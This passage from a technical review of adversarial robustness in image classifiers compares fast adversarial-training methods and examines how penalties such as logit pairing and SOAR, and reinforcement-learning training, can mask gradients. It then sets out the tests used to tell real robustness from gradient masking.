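Label smoothing complicates the comparison between attacks. Every network in the benchmark used a smoothing of 0.4. The paper argues that this favours no method because all of them use it. But smoothing could affect how well an attack on cross-entropy works, since the attack can raise the loss without changing the predicted label.

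You and Lee's results for the same methods on the same dataset and architecture suggest that the training recipe matters a great deal. They list neither label smoothing nor weight averaging in their settings. They test SSAT under the name FGSM-CKPT, and their PGD-50 attack uses ten restarts.

| Training | PGD-10 | PGD-50, ten restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 52.99% | 51.82% | 48.33% |
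| GradAlign | 49.89% | 47.74% | 45.75% |
| N-FGSM | 49.12% | 47.36% | 45.17% |
| SSAT | 41.19% | 37.42% | 37.22% |

For SSAT, the two papers agree to within about a point under AutoAttack but differ by 14 points under PGD-50. SSAT's 13-point gap in the benchmark therefore seems to depend on the recipe, not just on SSAT, and the missing restarts may contribute. For GradAlign and N-FGSM, the extra steps and restarts remove about two points here, roughly as much as switching to AutoAttack does. So the benchmark's pattern, in which extra steps barely matter but a new attack matters a lot, may not hold for networks trained in other ways.

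The benchmark also doesn't give a perturbation radius, though its scores look like those usual at 8/255. More importantly, it has no FGSM column, so it doesn't show how effective a one-step attack would be. A small drop from PGD-10 to PGD-50 shows only that ten steps are nearly as effective as fifty.

### Training time

The benchmark's timings are easier to interpret than its accuracies:

| Training | CIFAR-10, minutes | Tiny-ImageNet, hours | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
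|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 117 | 7.9 | 19.77% |
| GradAlign | 94 | 10.0 | 17.87% |
| ELLE | 49 | 5.4 | 18.81% |
| LIET | 43 | 3.2 | 19.88% |
| SSAT | 35 | 2.6 | 11.94% |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 2.3 | 18.79% |

GradAlign takes a fifth less time than ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 and a quarter more on Tiny-ImageNet, and it is less robust on both. In You and Lee's tests, GradAlign was slower even on CIFAR-10, where it took 3.02 hours and ten-step PGD training took 2.34. ELLE takes about half as long as GradAlign, but N-FGSM is faster than ELLE and equally robust on Tiny-ImageNet.

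### FGSM against PGD, and other datasets

The appendices of *SORA* supply the missing FGSM results. These are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, on a PreActResNet-18:

| Training | FGSM | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | FGSM minus PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 53.32% | 47.16% | 42.48% | 6.2 |
| GradAlign | 53.11% | 47.02% | 42.49% | 6.1 |
| ELLE | 52.59% | 45.10% | 40.63% | 7.5 |
| N-FGSM | 53.32% | 48.73% | 43.95% | 4.6 |
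| SORA | 53.67% | 48.64% | 43.83% | 5.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 54.38% | 50.60% | 46.15% | 3.8 |

All six networks score within two points of each other under FGSM, a one-step attack, but their scores spread over more than five points under PGD-10. ELLE and GradAlign, the two methods that penalise non-linearity, leave wider gaps between FGSM and PGD-10 scores than N-FGSM, which has no penalty. GradAlign scores almost the same as a plain random start, so its penalty made no measurable difference on this network, where the random start did not collapse.

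GradAlign's advantage appears when the random start does fail. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three seeds, on other architectures and on two medical datasets:

| Dataset and network | FGSM, random start | GradAlign | ELLE | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.15% | 42.49% | 40.33% | 43.96% | 43.97% | 42.24% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28 | 0.00% | 43.63% | 16.89% | 45.26% | 44.96% | 42.69% |
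| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28 | 0.00% | 7.74% | 0.67% | 23.74% | 23.77% | 22.29% |
| PathMNIST, ResNet-18 | 1.50% | 0.72% | 36.22% | 9.15% | 38.94% | 42.36% |
| TissueMNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.06% | 2.78% | 46.92% | 48.40% | 47.36% | 47.15% |

GradAlign prevented failure on both CIFAR-10 networks but not in the other three rows. ELLE did well on the medical images and badly on the Wide-ResNets, where its penalty can overflow. N-FGSM failed only on PathMNIST. SORA worked in every row, but its designers ran the test. They report that they spent at least as long tuning many of the rival methods as their own, and found no settings for those methods that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere.

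A stronger penalty might have made GradAlign work in some of these cases, but having to search for the right strength on each new dataset removes much of the method's speed advantage.

Two-step PGD training also stayed robust in every row, and on PathMNIST it was more robust than SORA. Qin and colleagues reported 0.0% for two steps, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already trained a robust two-step network at 8/255 by using a step of half the radius and the training schedule of Wong and colleagues. Two-step training can still collapse at larger radii. It needs three forward and backward passes per batch, one more than FGSM, which increases training time by about half, while GradAlign's penalty triples it.

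## Can a penalty weaken the gradient without removing the adversarial examples?

Training can satisfy a penalty on logits or gradients by making the attacker's gradient less useful, while leaving the adversarial examples in place. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), a network trained on handwritten digits with a penalty on the size of its logits kept 70.6% accuracy under a standard 40-step attack, but only 5.0% under an attack with larger steps and many more starting points. Some of these penalties add a little real robustness, mostly when training also uses attacked images.

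### How confidence hides the gradient

With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the logit margin m, the true class's logit minus the wrong one's. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its slope with respect to m is 1/(1 + eᵐ). The pixel gradient is this slope times the gradient of the margin, so at large margins it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time m grows by 1. If an attacker maximises the margin loss, −m, instead, the size of the slope is 1 at every margin.

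| Logit margin m | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1 |

A small slope does not by itself weaken FGSM or PGD under the max-norm limit, because both use only the gradient's signs. The trouble comes from rounding. If p is the probability of the true class, the pixel gradient is

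$$(p-1)\,\nabla z_{\text{true}} + (1-p)\,\nabla z_{\text{wrong}}$$

Software usually computes the two coefficients separately. In single precision, p rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, which removes the true-class term. The wrong-class term remains because its coefficient is the wrong class's tiny probability. If brightening a pixel raises the true logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong logit at a rate of 1, the exact gradient is −2(1 − p), so the attack should darken the pixel. After rounding, only the positive wrong-class term is left, so FGSM brightens the pixel instead. At margins of around 100, that term also rounds to zero, and FGSM leaves the pixel unchanged. The gradient of the margin loss is −2 at every margin, so it always gives the right direction here.

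Pan describes how a network's gradient could weaken unnoticed. If a change to the last layer widens the margins without changing any prediction, clean accuracy stays the same while the cross-entropy gradient decays exponentially. Attacks with few steps then stall on the flat part of the surface. After an FGSM-trained network collapsed, Pan measured accuracy rising to 86% under three PGD steps of 2/255, even though ten steps broke the network. The shorter attack was also limited by distance, since its three steps could cover at most 6/255 of the 8/255 radius.

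### Does a small gradient make a network robust?

In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) computed the squared length of the gradient on CIFAR-10 test images, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. It averaged 395 for an ordinary network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. They reasoned that if the gradient becomes extremely small, gradient attacks will probably fail however many steps they take.

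Their own measurements are evidence against this. Among correctly classified images, the smallest squared gradient length was lower for the ordinary network (3.0 × 10⁻³²) than for the adversarially trained one (2.6 × 10⁻²⁶), yet PGD defeats ordinary networks on nearly every image. The averages mostly reflect misclassified images. On the ordinary network, these images averaged about 7,400 and accounted for about 94% of the mean, though they made up only about 5% of the test set.

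Wang and Zhang train on one-step attacks and also perturb the labels. They move some probability from the true class to the wrong classes, giving the most to those with the lowest predicted probability. Label smoothing is the special case in which the wrong classes share it equally. If half the probability is split equally among nine wrong classes, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, so a network that fits these labels will not lose its gradient through overconfidence.

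Such labels can still misdirect an attack on cross-entropy. When nine wrong classes are equally likely, the gradient averages nine directions, one towards each class, and these cancel on pixels where they have opposite signs. An attacker who targets one class at a time avoids this cancellation.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to adversarial training that pulls together a network's logits on a clean image x and on its attacked version x̃. For a batch of n images, the method, known as ALP, minimises

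$$J + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i)\big\|_2^2$$

where f gives the logits and J is the usual loss on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Kannan and colleagues argued that ordinary adversarial training gives both images the same label but no information that the attacked image resembles that particular clean one.

Their main result was on ImageNet at a radius of 16/255, against attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong class. An Inception v3 network classified 27.9% of attacked images correctly when trained with ALP, 3.9% with adversarial training alone, and 0.7% with ordinary training. In a separate test on ResNet-101, ALP reached 30.2% and label smoothing 1.6%.

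The attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each, so they could move a pixel by no more than 20/255. Because the allowed range is 32/255 wide, a run that started near one edge could not reach the other.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a ResNet that the ALP team had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then ran PGD until it converged, or for at most 1,000 steps. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network predict the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

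They also plotted the loss along the sign of the gradient and along a random pattern of plus and minus ones. Around some images, ALP produced a bumpier surface than ordinary training, with a lower loss close to the image. PGD generally needed more steps on the ALP network than on an undefended one, but at 16/255 both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy. ALP therefore slowed the attack without stopping it, which is the opposite of what a smoother surface should do.

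The 27.9% and 0.6% results come from two different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the new result but said their published figures came from models they had not released.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticised ALP's training objective, which keeps the loss on clean images and uses a training attack that pushes images towards a chosen wrong class instead of away from the true one. Mosbach and colleagues later tested the choice of training attack on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. For adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images, switching to an untargeted training attack raised accuracy under their strongest test from 9.4% to 17.9%.

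### Pairing and squeezing without attacked images

Kannan and colleagues also proposed two penalties that need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing penalises the squared distance between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes. This squared distance averages twice the total variance of the logits, so the penalty pulls all logits towards their mean. Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits directly. Both work best with Gaussian noise added to the training images.

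These penalties barely increase training time, and at first they seemed effective. On MNIST, logit squeezing gave 86.4% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Noise alone gave about 25%.

Smaller logits alone could not explain such a result, since rescaling a two-class network's logits does not change the gradient signs that PGD follows. The penalties must also have changed the shape of the loss surface, and Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima when they plotted it. They retrained the networks and attacked them on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual radius. Their default attack uses 40 steps on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, and their strongest attack uses more and larger steps and many restarts.

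| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, 200 larger steps | MNIST, 10,000 restarts | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, 400 steps and 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, labels learned from clean images only | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half attacked images | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
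| Half attacked images, with ALP | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| All attacked images | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| All attacked images, with ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 8.1%, falling to 6.4% with restarts |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing failed on both datasets. On MNIST, larger steps carried PGD over some of the bumps in the loss surface, and restarts let it avoid the rest. For some images, only rare starting points led to a high loss. If three starts in 10,000 succeed, an attacker needs to try 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one that works.

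SPSA, which uses only loss values, also missed adversarial examples. It left the logit-squeezing network with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, which is lower than under default PGD but well above the 39.0% under PGD with larger steps. A local maximum can trap any method that climbs in small steps, whether or not it has the exact gradient.

ALP kept some robustness even when the network learned its labels from clean images only. On CIFAR-10, this version had 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, 3.4 points higher than training with half the images attacked. The test covered 1,000 images, so the difference is between two and three times its sampling error. On MNIST, the two methods differed by only 0.7 points, which is within the sampling error. When training used only attacked images, adding ALP slightly lowered accuracy under the strongest attack on both datasets.

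The results on Tiny ImageNet were weaker. The accuracy of a released ALP network fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under a stronger attack. Adding ALP to training on only attacked images raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 0.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gains are real or come from a distorted loss surface.

Their plots also show that a bumpy loss surface does not prove masking. On MNIST, the loss for the version of ALP that learned labels from clean images had a local maximum at the image itself, where a gradient attack might easily stall. This version still resisted an attack with 10,000 restarts about as well as adversarial training did.

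### SOAR: a penalty that confidence can satisfy

Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, tried to penalise the worst-case loss directly, using both the gradient and the curvature. They approximate the loss as a quadratic and bound how far it can rise within the attacker's box. Maximising a quadratic over a box is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so they replace the box with the smallest Euclidean ball that contains it. For an input with d entries, the rise is then at most

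$$\frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{H}z\|_2 - \frac{1}{2}$$

Here **H** is the Hessian with the gradient attached as an extra row and column, and z is a random Gaussian vector. Training estimates the average from one z per image because using more did not help significantly.

Ma and colleagues worked through logistic regression to see how this approach might fail. Let A be the largest change that an attacker inside the ball can make to the logit margin. The quadratic approximation then predicts a maximum rise of

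$$(1-p)\,A + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,A^2$$

Both terms contain 1 − p, so training can shrink them by making the classifier more confident. For example, doubling all the weights doubles both the margin and A:

| Quantity | Original weights | Doubled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit margin | 5 | 10 |
| Largest change in the margin, A | 8 | 16 |
| Predicted rise in loss | 0.27 | 0.0065 |
| True worst-case loss | 3.05 | 6.00 |

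The predicted increase in loss shrinks about fortyfold, while the true worst-case loss nearly doubles. The attacker can change the classifier's label in both cases, so a penalty on the predicted increase would reward changes that mask the classifier's weakness without removing it.

To avoid this, SOAR computes its penalty at a shifted point. Training adds random noise of up to half the radius to the image, takes one signed gradient step of the same size, and keeps the result within half the radius of the image. The loss at this point replaces the clean loss, so SOAR also includes a weak form of one-step adversarial training. If the shift lowers the margin in the example above by half of A, the predicted rise from the shifted point is 8.4 with the original weights and 15.3 with the doubled ones. Larger weights therefore no longer reduce the penalty.

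This change did not fully solve the problem. SOAR improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN under PGD on cross-entropy, but Ma and colleagues report that it was vulnerable to AutoAttack, so they claim improved robustness only against the cross-entropy attack. Saturated gradients could explain the difference because they would weaken that attack most, but AutoAttack differs from it in more than the choice of loss, so the cause is uncertain.

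### Where to anchor a consistency penalty

Like ALP, Pan's training method pairs clean and attacked logits, but it uses a one-step attack, which takes a signed step from random noise δ₀. It also adds a second penalty on the differences between these logits across the whole batch.

Comparing the attacked image with the starting point x + δ₀ would save computation, because the attack already computes the logits there. Pan argues that this makes the penalty self-referential. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits at the starting point and s is the sign of the loss gradient there, the penalty is approximately

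$$\|f(x+\delta_0+\varepsilon s) - f(x+\delta_0)\|_2^2 \approx \varepsilon^2\,\|J s\|_2^2$$

ignoring any clipping. The penalty therefore rewards training for flattening the surface along the very direction the attack uses. The next attack gets a less useful gradient, which makes the penalty easier to satisfy again. With the clean image as the anchor, the comparison covers the random noise as well as the gradient step, and the loss on the label also constrains the clean logits.

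Pan states that this feedback loop destroyed the network's robustness, but the published runs only partly support this. One run anchored at the starting point scored 49.85% under AutoAttack, close to the main method's average of 50.45%. Three other runs, with a heavier penalty and no separate pass on the clean image, ended between 5.07% and 7.80%. The loop may develop only under a strong penalty, but the heavier penalty could also have caused the failures in some other way.

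A clean anchor does not prevent masking either. Without resets, the two CIFAR-10 runs that did not collapse averaged 50.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. The two that collapsed reached 92.58% and 92.37% on clean images and 25.62% and 24.61% under 50-step PGD, but only 7.57% and 7.48% under AutoAttack.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Training can produce a misleading gradient without an explicit penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a class, half the time by sampling from its output probabilities and half the time by choosing uniformly among all the classes. Training then makes correct guesses more likely.

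On average, this is similar to ordinary training. With ten classes, the chance of guessing the true class is 0.5p + 0.05, where p is the probability the network gives it. The average update for an image is therefore the ordinary cross-entropy update multiplied by a number between 0.05 and 0.55. The method differs from ordinary training in the random variation around that average, the lower weight on images with low p, and the length of training, which was 2,000 epochs instead of 100.

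Training a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy under a 250-step PGD attack, with a Euclidean radius of 7, from 5.00% to 55.77%. Zou and colleagues attribute the gain to smaller gradients and unstable attack directions. The cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 on the ordinary network and −0.2 on the one trained with reinforcement learning. A negative cosine means the attack tends to reverse direction, as it would if it were stepping back and forth across a ridge.

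Their explanation based on gradient size is weaker because their attack rescales each gradient to length 1 before taking a step. Only the gradient's direction then affects the step, unless the gradient is so close to zero that it causes numerical problems.

They tested the same type of network in several other ways. The adversarially trained versions in the table used FGSM at 3/255.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, adversarial | Reinforcement learning, adversarial |
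|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, Euclidean radius 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| Perturbations built on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
| PGD, max-norm radius 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% | 25.08% | 38.49% |
| PGD, max-norm radius 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% | 1.44% | 8.49% |
| APGD-CE | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

These results show gradient masking only for reinforcement learning. Perturbations computed on the ordinarily trained network did far more damage than PGD with full access to the target's gradients. The target's advantage over ordinary training also nearly disappeared under APGD-CE and Square Attack.

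A perturbation that changes each entry of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 16/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 3.48, so an attacker with a Euclidean radius of 3.5 could also use it. The network trained by reinforcement learning scored 65.52% under Euclidean PGD at that radius but only 4.18% under max-norm PGD at 16/255. So for at least 61% of the test images, the Euclidean attack missed adversarial examples that existed within its limit.

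The Euclidean attack also seems to have been weak on other networks. At a radius of 7, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy and a pretrained version kept 67.61%. Zou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks learn smoother representations, but a failed attack is a more likely explanation than real robustness. The ordinary ResNet-18 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested had 0.0% accuracy at 8/255, where no perturbation has a Euclidean length above 1.74, about a quarter of the radius Zou and colleagues used.

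Zou and colleagues accept that adversarial examples remain, but count the disrupted gradient as a practical defence because it forces attackers to use better methods. The extra effort is small, because an attacker can switch to signed steps or build perturbations on an ordinary network. Zou and colleagues trained an ordinary network in about 20 minutes on one GPU, compared with about 300 minutes for their own network.

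Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave some real robustness. The combined network beat the ordinary adversarially trained one by about 13 points under Square Attack and by 21 points on perturbations built on the ordinary network, and neither test uses the target's gradients. It also had twenty times as many epochs of adversarial training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gain. The combined network still partly masked its gradient, since in the transfer experiment it kept 46.91% accuracy against perturbations built on itself but only 22.56% against those built on the ordinary adversarially trained network.

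## Which tests separate real smoothness from gradient masking?

No single test separates real smoothness from gradient masking. FGSM and PGD can leave a network with almost the same accuracy either because its loss is smooth and both attacks come close to the worst perturbation, or because its gradients are masked and both attacks fail for the same reason. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs attacks that do not share the suspected fault, such as one with a different loss or one that uses no gradients.

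### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest masking. In each, an attack does worse than expected given its advantages. They warn that the list may not cover every case, and a masked network can show none of the five.

A one-step attack should not succeed more often than a many-step attack at the same radius. PGD can reach any point that FGSM can, so if FGSM lowers accuracy more, PGD has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. But this check misses masking that affects only one-step attacks. After catastrophic overfitting, a network passes the check because its accuracy is high under FGSM and near zero under PGD.

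For the same reason, passing by a wide margin is evidence against smoothness. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports 76.31% accuracy under one PGD step and 43.65% under 20, and counts this as a pass. This suggests the 20-step attack did not get stuck, but the one-step attack missed adversarial examples for nearly a third of the images. One PGD step matches FGSM only if it covers the full radius.

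Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks either, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. A masked network can still pass this test if the black-box attack is weak. Perturbations built on another network often become much less effective when transferred, so even a badly impaired white-box PGD attack may fool the network more often. Comparing results image by image is more sensitive than comparing averages, because each image on which only the black-box attack succeeds has an adversarial example that the white-box attack missed. A few such images are normal even on a smooth network.

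An attacker with no limit on the perturbation can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found networks whose accuracy did not fall to zero. These networks classify bubbles on scanned ballots as filled or blank, and were trained normally, with no defence. The table shows accuracy for two ResNet-20 networks, one trained only on blank and fully filled bubbles and the other also trained on ambiguous marks. A perturbation limit of 255/255 lets the attacker change every pixel to any value.

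| Training images | Attack | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ambiguous marks | FGSM | 72.1% | 66.8% | 64.2% | 48.0% |
| With ambiguous marks | PGD | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| With ambiguous marks | APGD, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks | APGD, margin loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only | FGSM | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
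| Clear marks only | PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | APGD, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | APGD, margin loss | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

The network trained with ambiguous marks passes the one-step check because PGD lowers its accuracy far more than FGSM does. Yet accuracy under PGD is 16.6% at every radius, probably because PGD never moves the images that are still classified correctly. In a separate test of this network, 179 of 1,000 images had a gradient of exactly zero at the first PGD step. Mahmood and colleagues attribute such zeros to rounding in very confident networks. In one of their examples, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6.

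The network trained on clear marks fails the unlimited test under PGD, but its accuracy at 4/255 may still be genuine, since it is also 100% under the margin attack. The FGSM results for this network are puzzling because all 1,000 images had a zero gradient at the first step of the zero-gradient test, so FGSM should not have been able to change them. Something else about the FGSM runs must have differed.

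A masked network can pass the unlimited test if its gradient is useless only near the image. Testers often increase the step size with the radius, and a large step can carry the attack past that region. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Keep It Real* that if a model fails at large radii, its accuracy at small ones is more likely to be genuine. This is weak evidence, because a masked network can also fail at large radii when the steps are large enough.

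Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points, but almost any network will pass this test. Suppose a score is linear in the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size. The best of 100,000 random points in the allowed perturbation box typically shifts the score by about 4.6% as much as FGSM does, and the best of 100 by about 2.6%. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* used 100 points per image and found no errors, as one would expect whether or not the gradient was useful for attacks.

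The random search also has to target images on which the gradient attack failed. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) instead reports average accuracy on random points, which does not show whether random search succeeded where PGD failed.

The last warning sign is an attack that does no more damage at a larger radius. Every perturbation allowed at a small radius is also allowed at a larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. Yet another of the ballot networks, a VGG-16, had 0% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss at 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. A network with masked gradients can still pass this test if the attack misses many adversarial examples at each radius but misses fewer as the radius grows.

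*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) adds a check that suits one-step attacks better. It tests whether the average loss under FGSM rises steadily with the radius. If the surface bends back along the FGSM direction, as it does after a collapse, the loss rises and then falls. The check covers only that direction.

### More steps and more starting points

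A short attack can greatly overstate a masked network's robustness. Pan measured 86% accuracy on a collapsed network under a three-step attack. Repeating that test with steps of 3/255 instead of 2/255 would show whether the original steps were too small for the attack to reach far enough. Pan also warns that comparing networks tested with different numbers of steps can rank them wrongly.

The usual remedy is to add steps until accuracy stops falling. Räber and colleagues did this for defences that compress and reconstruct an ImageNet photograph before a classifier labels it. These are the results for CRDR, a learned compression model, in a setting that favours realistic reconstructions:

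| PGD steps | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 24.36% | 13.86% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 10.86% | 4.06% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.86% | 2.54% |
| 200 | 19.94% | 7.46% | 1.84% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 6.46% | 1.30% |

At 4/255, going from 200 steps to 400 lowered accuracy by only 0.72 points, so this attack had nearly converged. Räber and colleagues used ten steps by default, which was far too few. In their main comparison, this defence has 34.50% accuracy at 4/255, almost twice its accuracy after 400 steps.

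Accuracy can also stop falling because the attack never worked. Another compression model, Hyperprior, had 79.20% accuracy on clean images and still had 77.84% after a 400-step attack at 16/255. Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector and reran the attack. Accuracy was 76.58%, so the real gradient was no more useful than a random one.

Any evaluation can easily include a control that runs the same attack with a random gradient. If the original attack does no better than the control, its failure is not evidence of robustness. Doing better shows only that the gradient is of some use, not that the attack comes close to the worst case.

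Restarts are less reliable when zero gradients are common. Mahmood and colleagues point out that an attack with a random start can still reach a point where the gradient is zero after its first step.

### Changing the loss

With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin loss rank all perturbations in the same order. If an attack does much better with the margin loss, the cross-entropy attack must have failed to maximize its own loss. In the two-class ballot experiments, switching APGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the accuracy of the network trained with ambiguous marks from 16.8% to 0% at 4/255, and from 64.4% to 0% with no limit on perturbation size.

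With ten classes, such a drop could mean either that masking stopped the cross-entropy attack or that the attack found the highest loss at a point that the network still classifies correctly. A tester can tell which by using the new loss in one-step attacks too, taking one signed step towards each wrong class and counting the image as misclassified if any step succeeds.

If a single step towards each class works almost as well as many steps, the logits are probably close to linear and cross-entropy was the wrong loss to maximise. If many steps work much better, either the logits are curved or the gradient at the image is misleading. A tester who uses the better loss only for the many-step attack cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the extra steps.

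### Going around the gradient

Some defences process the image in a way that gives a wrong or useless gradient. Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack them. BPDA runs the real defence to compute the loss, but replaces the processing step with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If that step barely changes the image, the simplest approximation is a function that returns the image unchanged.

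Räber and colleagues tried this approximation and a second one, a neural network trained to imitate the compression model. They also built perturbations on the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the defence would. The table gives accuracy at 4/255 with ten steps:

| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| PGD with the real gradient | 78.84% | 35.88% |
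| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.76% | 59.80% |
| BPDA, treating compression as doing nothing | 10.94% | 56.36% |
| BPDA, with the imitation network | 0.98% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior shows the black-box warning sign, since an attacker who did not know about the compression did far more damage than one who used its gradient. Attacking through the imitation network removed nearly all the remaining accuracy. For CRDR, the real gradient did more damage than any substitute, so its robustness does not come mainly from the kind of masking seen in Hyperprior. But all these attacks increase the loss in small steps, so they could share a different weakness.

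Square Attack partly avoids this weakness because it searches at random. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) compares its own 100-step gradient attack with AutoAttack on MNIST. The two performed similarly on some defences, but the gradient attack was much weaker on a few, mainly because AutoAttack includes Square Attack.

Low accuracy under a gradient-free or transfer attack proves that adversarial examples exist. High accuracy is much less informative, because these attacks are often weaker than PGD when the gradient is reliable.

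### AutoAttack and attacks built for one defence

AutoAttack combines several of these tests. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says it has become the default benchmark. It catches networks that longer PGD attacks miss. One of Pan's collapsed networks passed the one-step check, scoring 74.0% under FGSM and 43.2% under PGD-10 on validation images, but scored only 7.5% under AutoAttack.

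A low AutoAttack score does not by itself identify the cause, so a tester should look at the four component attacks separately.

Running a second strong attack can reveal problems that a single attack misses. Pan's comparison of fast training methods reports accuracy under AutoAttack and a constraint-relaxation attack. On CIFAR-10, the two average accuracies differ by less than 0.2 points for every method except ELLE, whose three networks averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack and 39.77% under the constraint-relaxation attack. At least one of the attacks must have missed many adversarial examples on the ELLE networks.

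Pan also compared which images survive AutoAttack. Healthy networks tend to agree on which images are hard, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 between pairs, while one collapsed network had a correlation of only 0.386, so an unusual set of surviving images may be worth investigating. But the images' difficulty without an attack already accounts for a correlation of 0.79, and Pan tested only 500 images.

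Fixed attacks have a more basic limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers developed and tuned these attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may stop them for reasons unrelated to robustness. They consider tests that ignore a defence's details to be of very limited use. The tester should instead ask why the defence might stop existing attacks, then design one that avoids the obstacle, such as BPDA with the imitation network.

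Running many similar attacks is no substitute for gradient-free attacks or attacks designed for the specific defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) breaks a published defence called Sabre after correcting one line of its code. Sabre's designers had tested it with five attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. When asked about missing tests, they replied that attacks without gradients were outside their threat model (the kind of attacker they had set out to resist). They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several attacks for each image, and left attacks designed for Sabre to future work.

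They also replied that many-step attacks would beat one-step attacks, as the check requires, if the many-step attacks changed only images that the network had classified correctly. An attack that also changes misclassified images can accidentally make the network classify some of them correctly, and so look weaker than it is. This problem goes away if an image counts as lost whenever the network gets either the clean or the attacked version wrong.

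### A procedure for testing the smoothness claim

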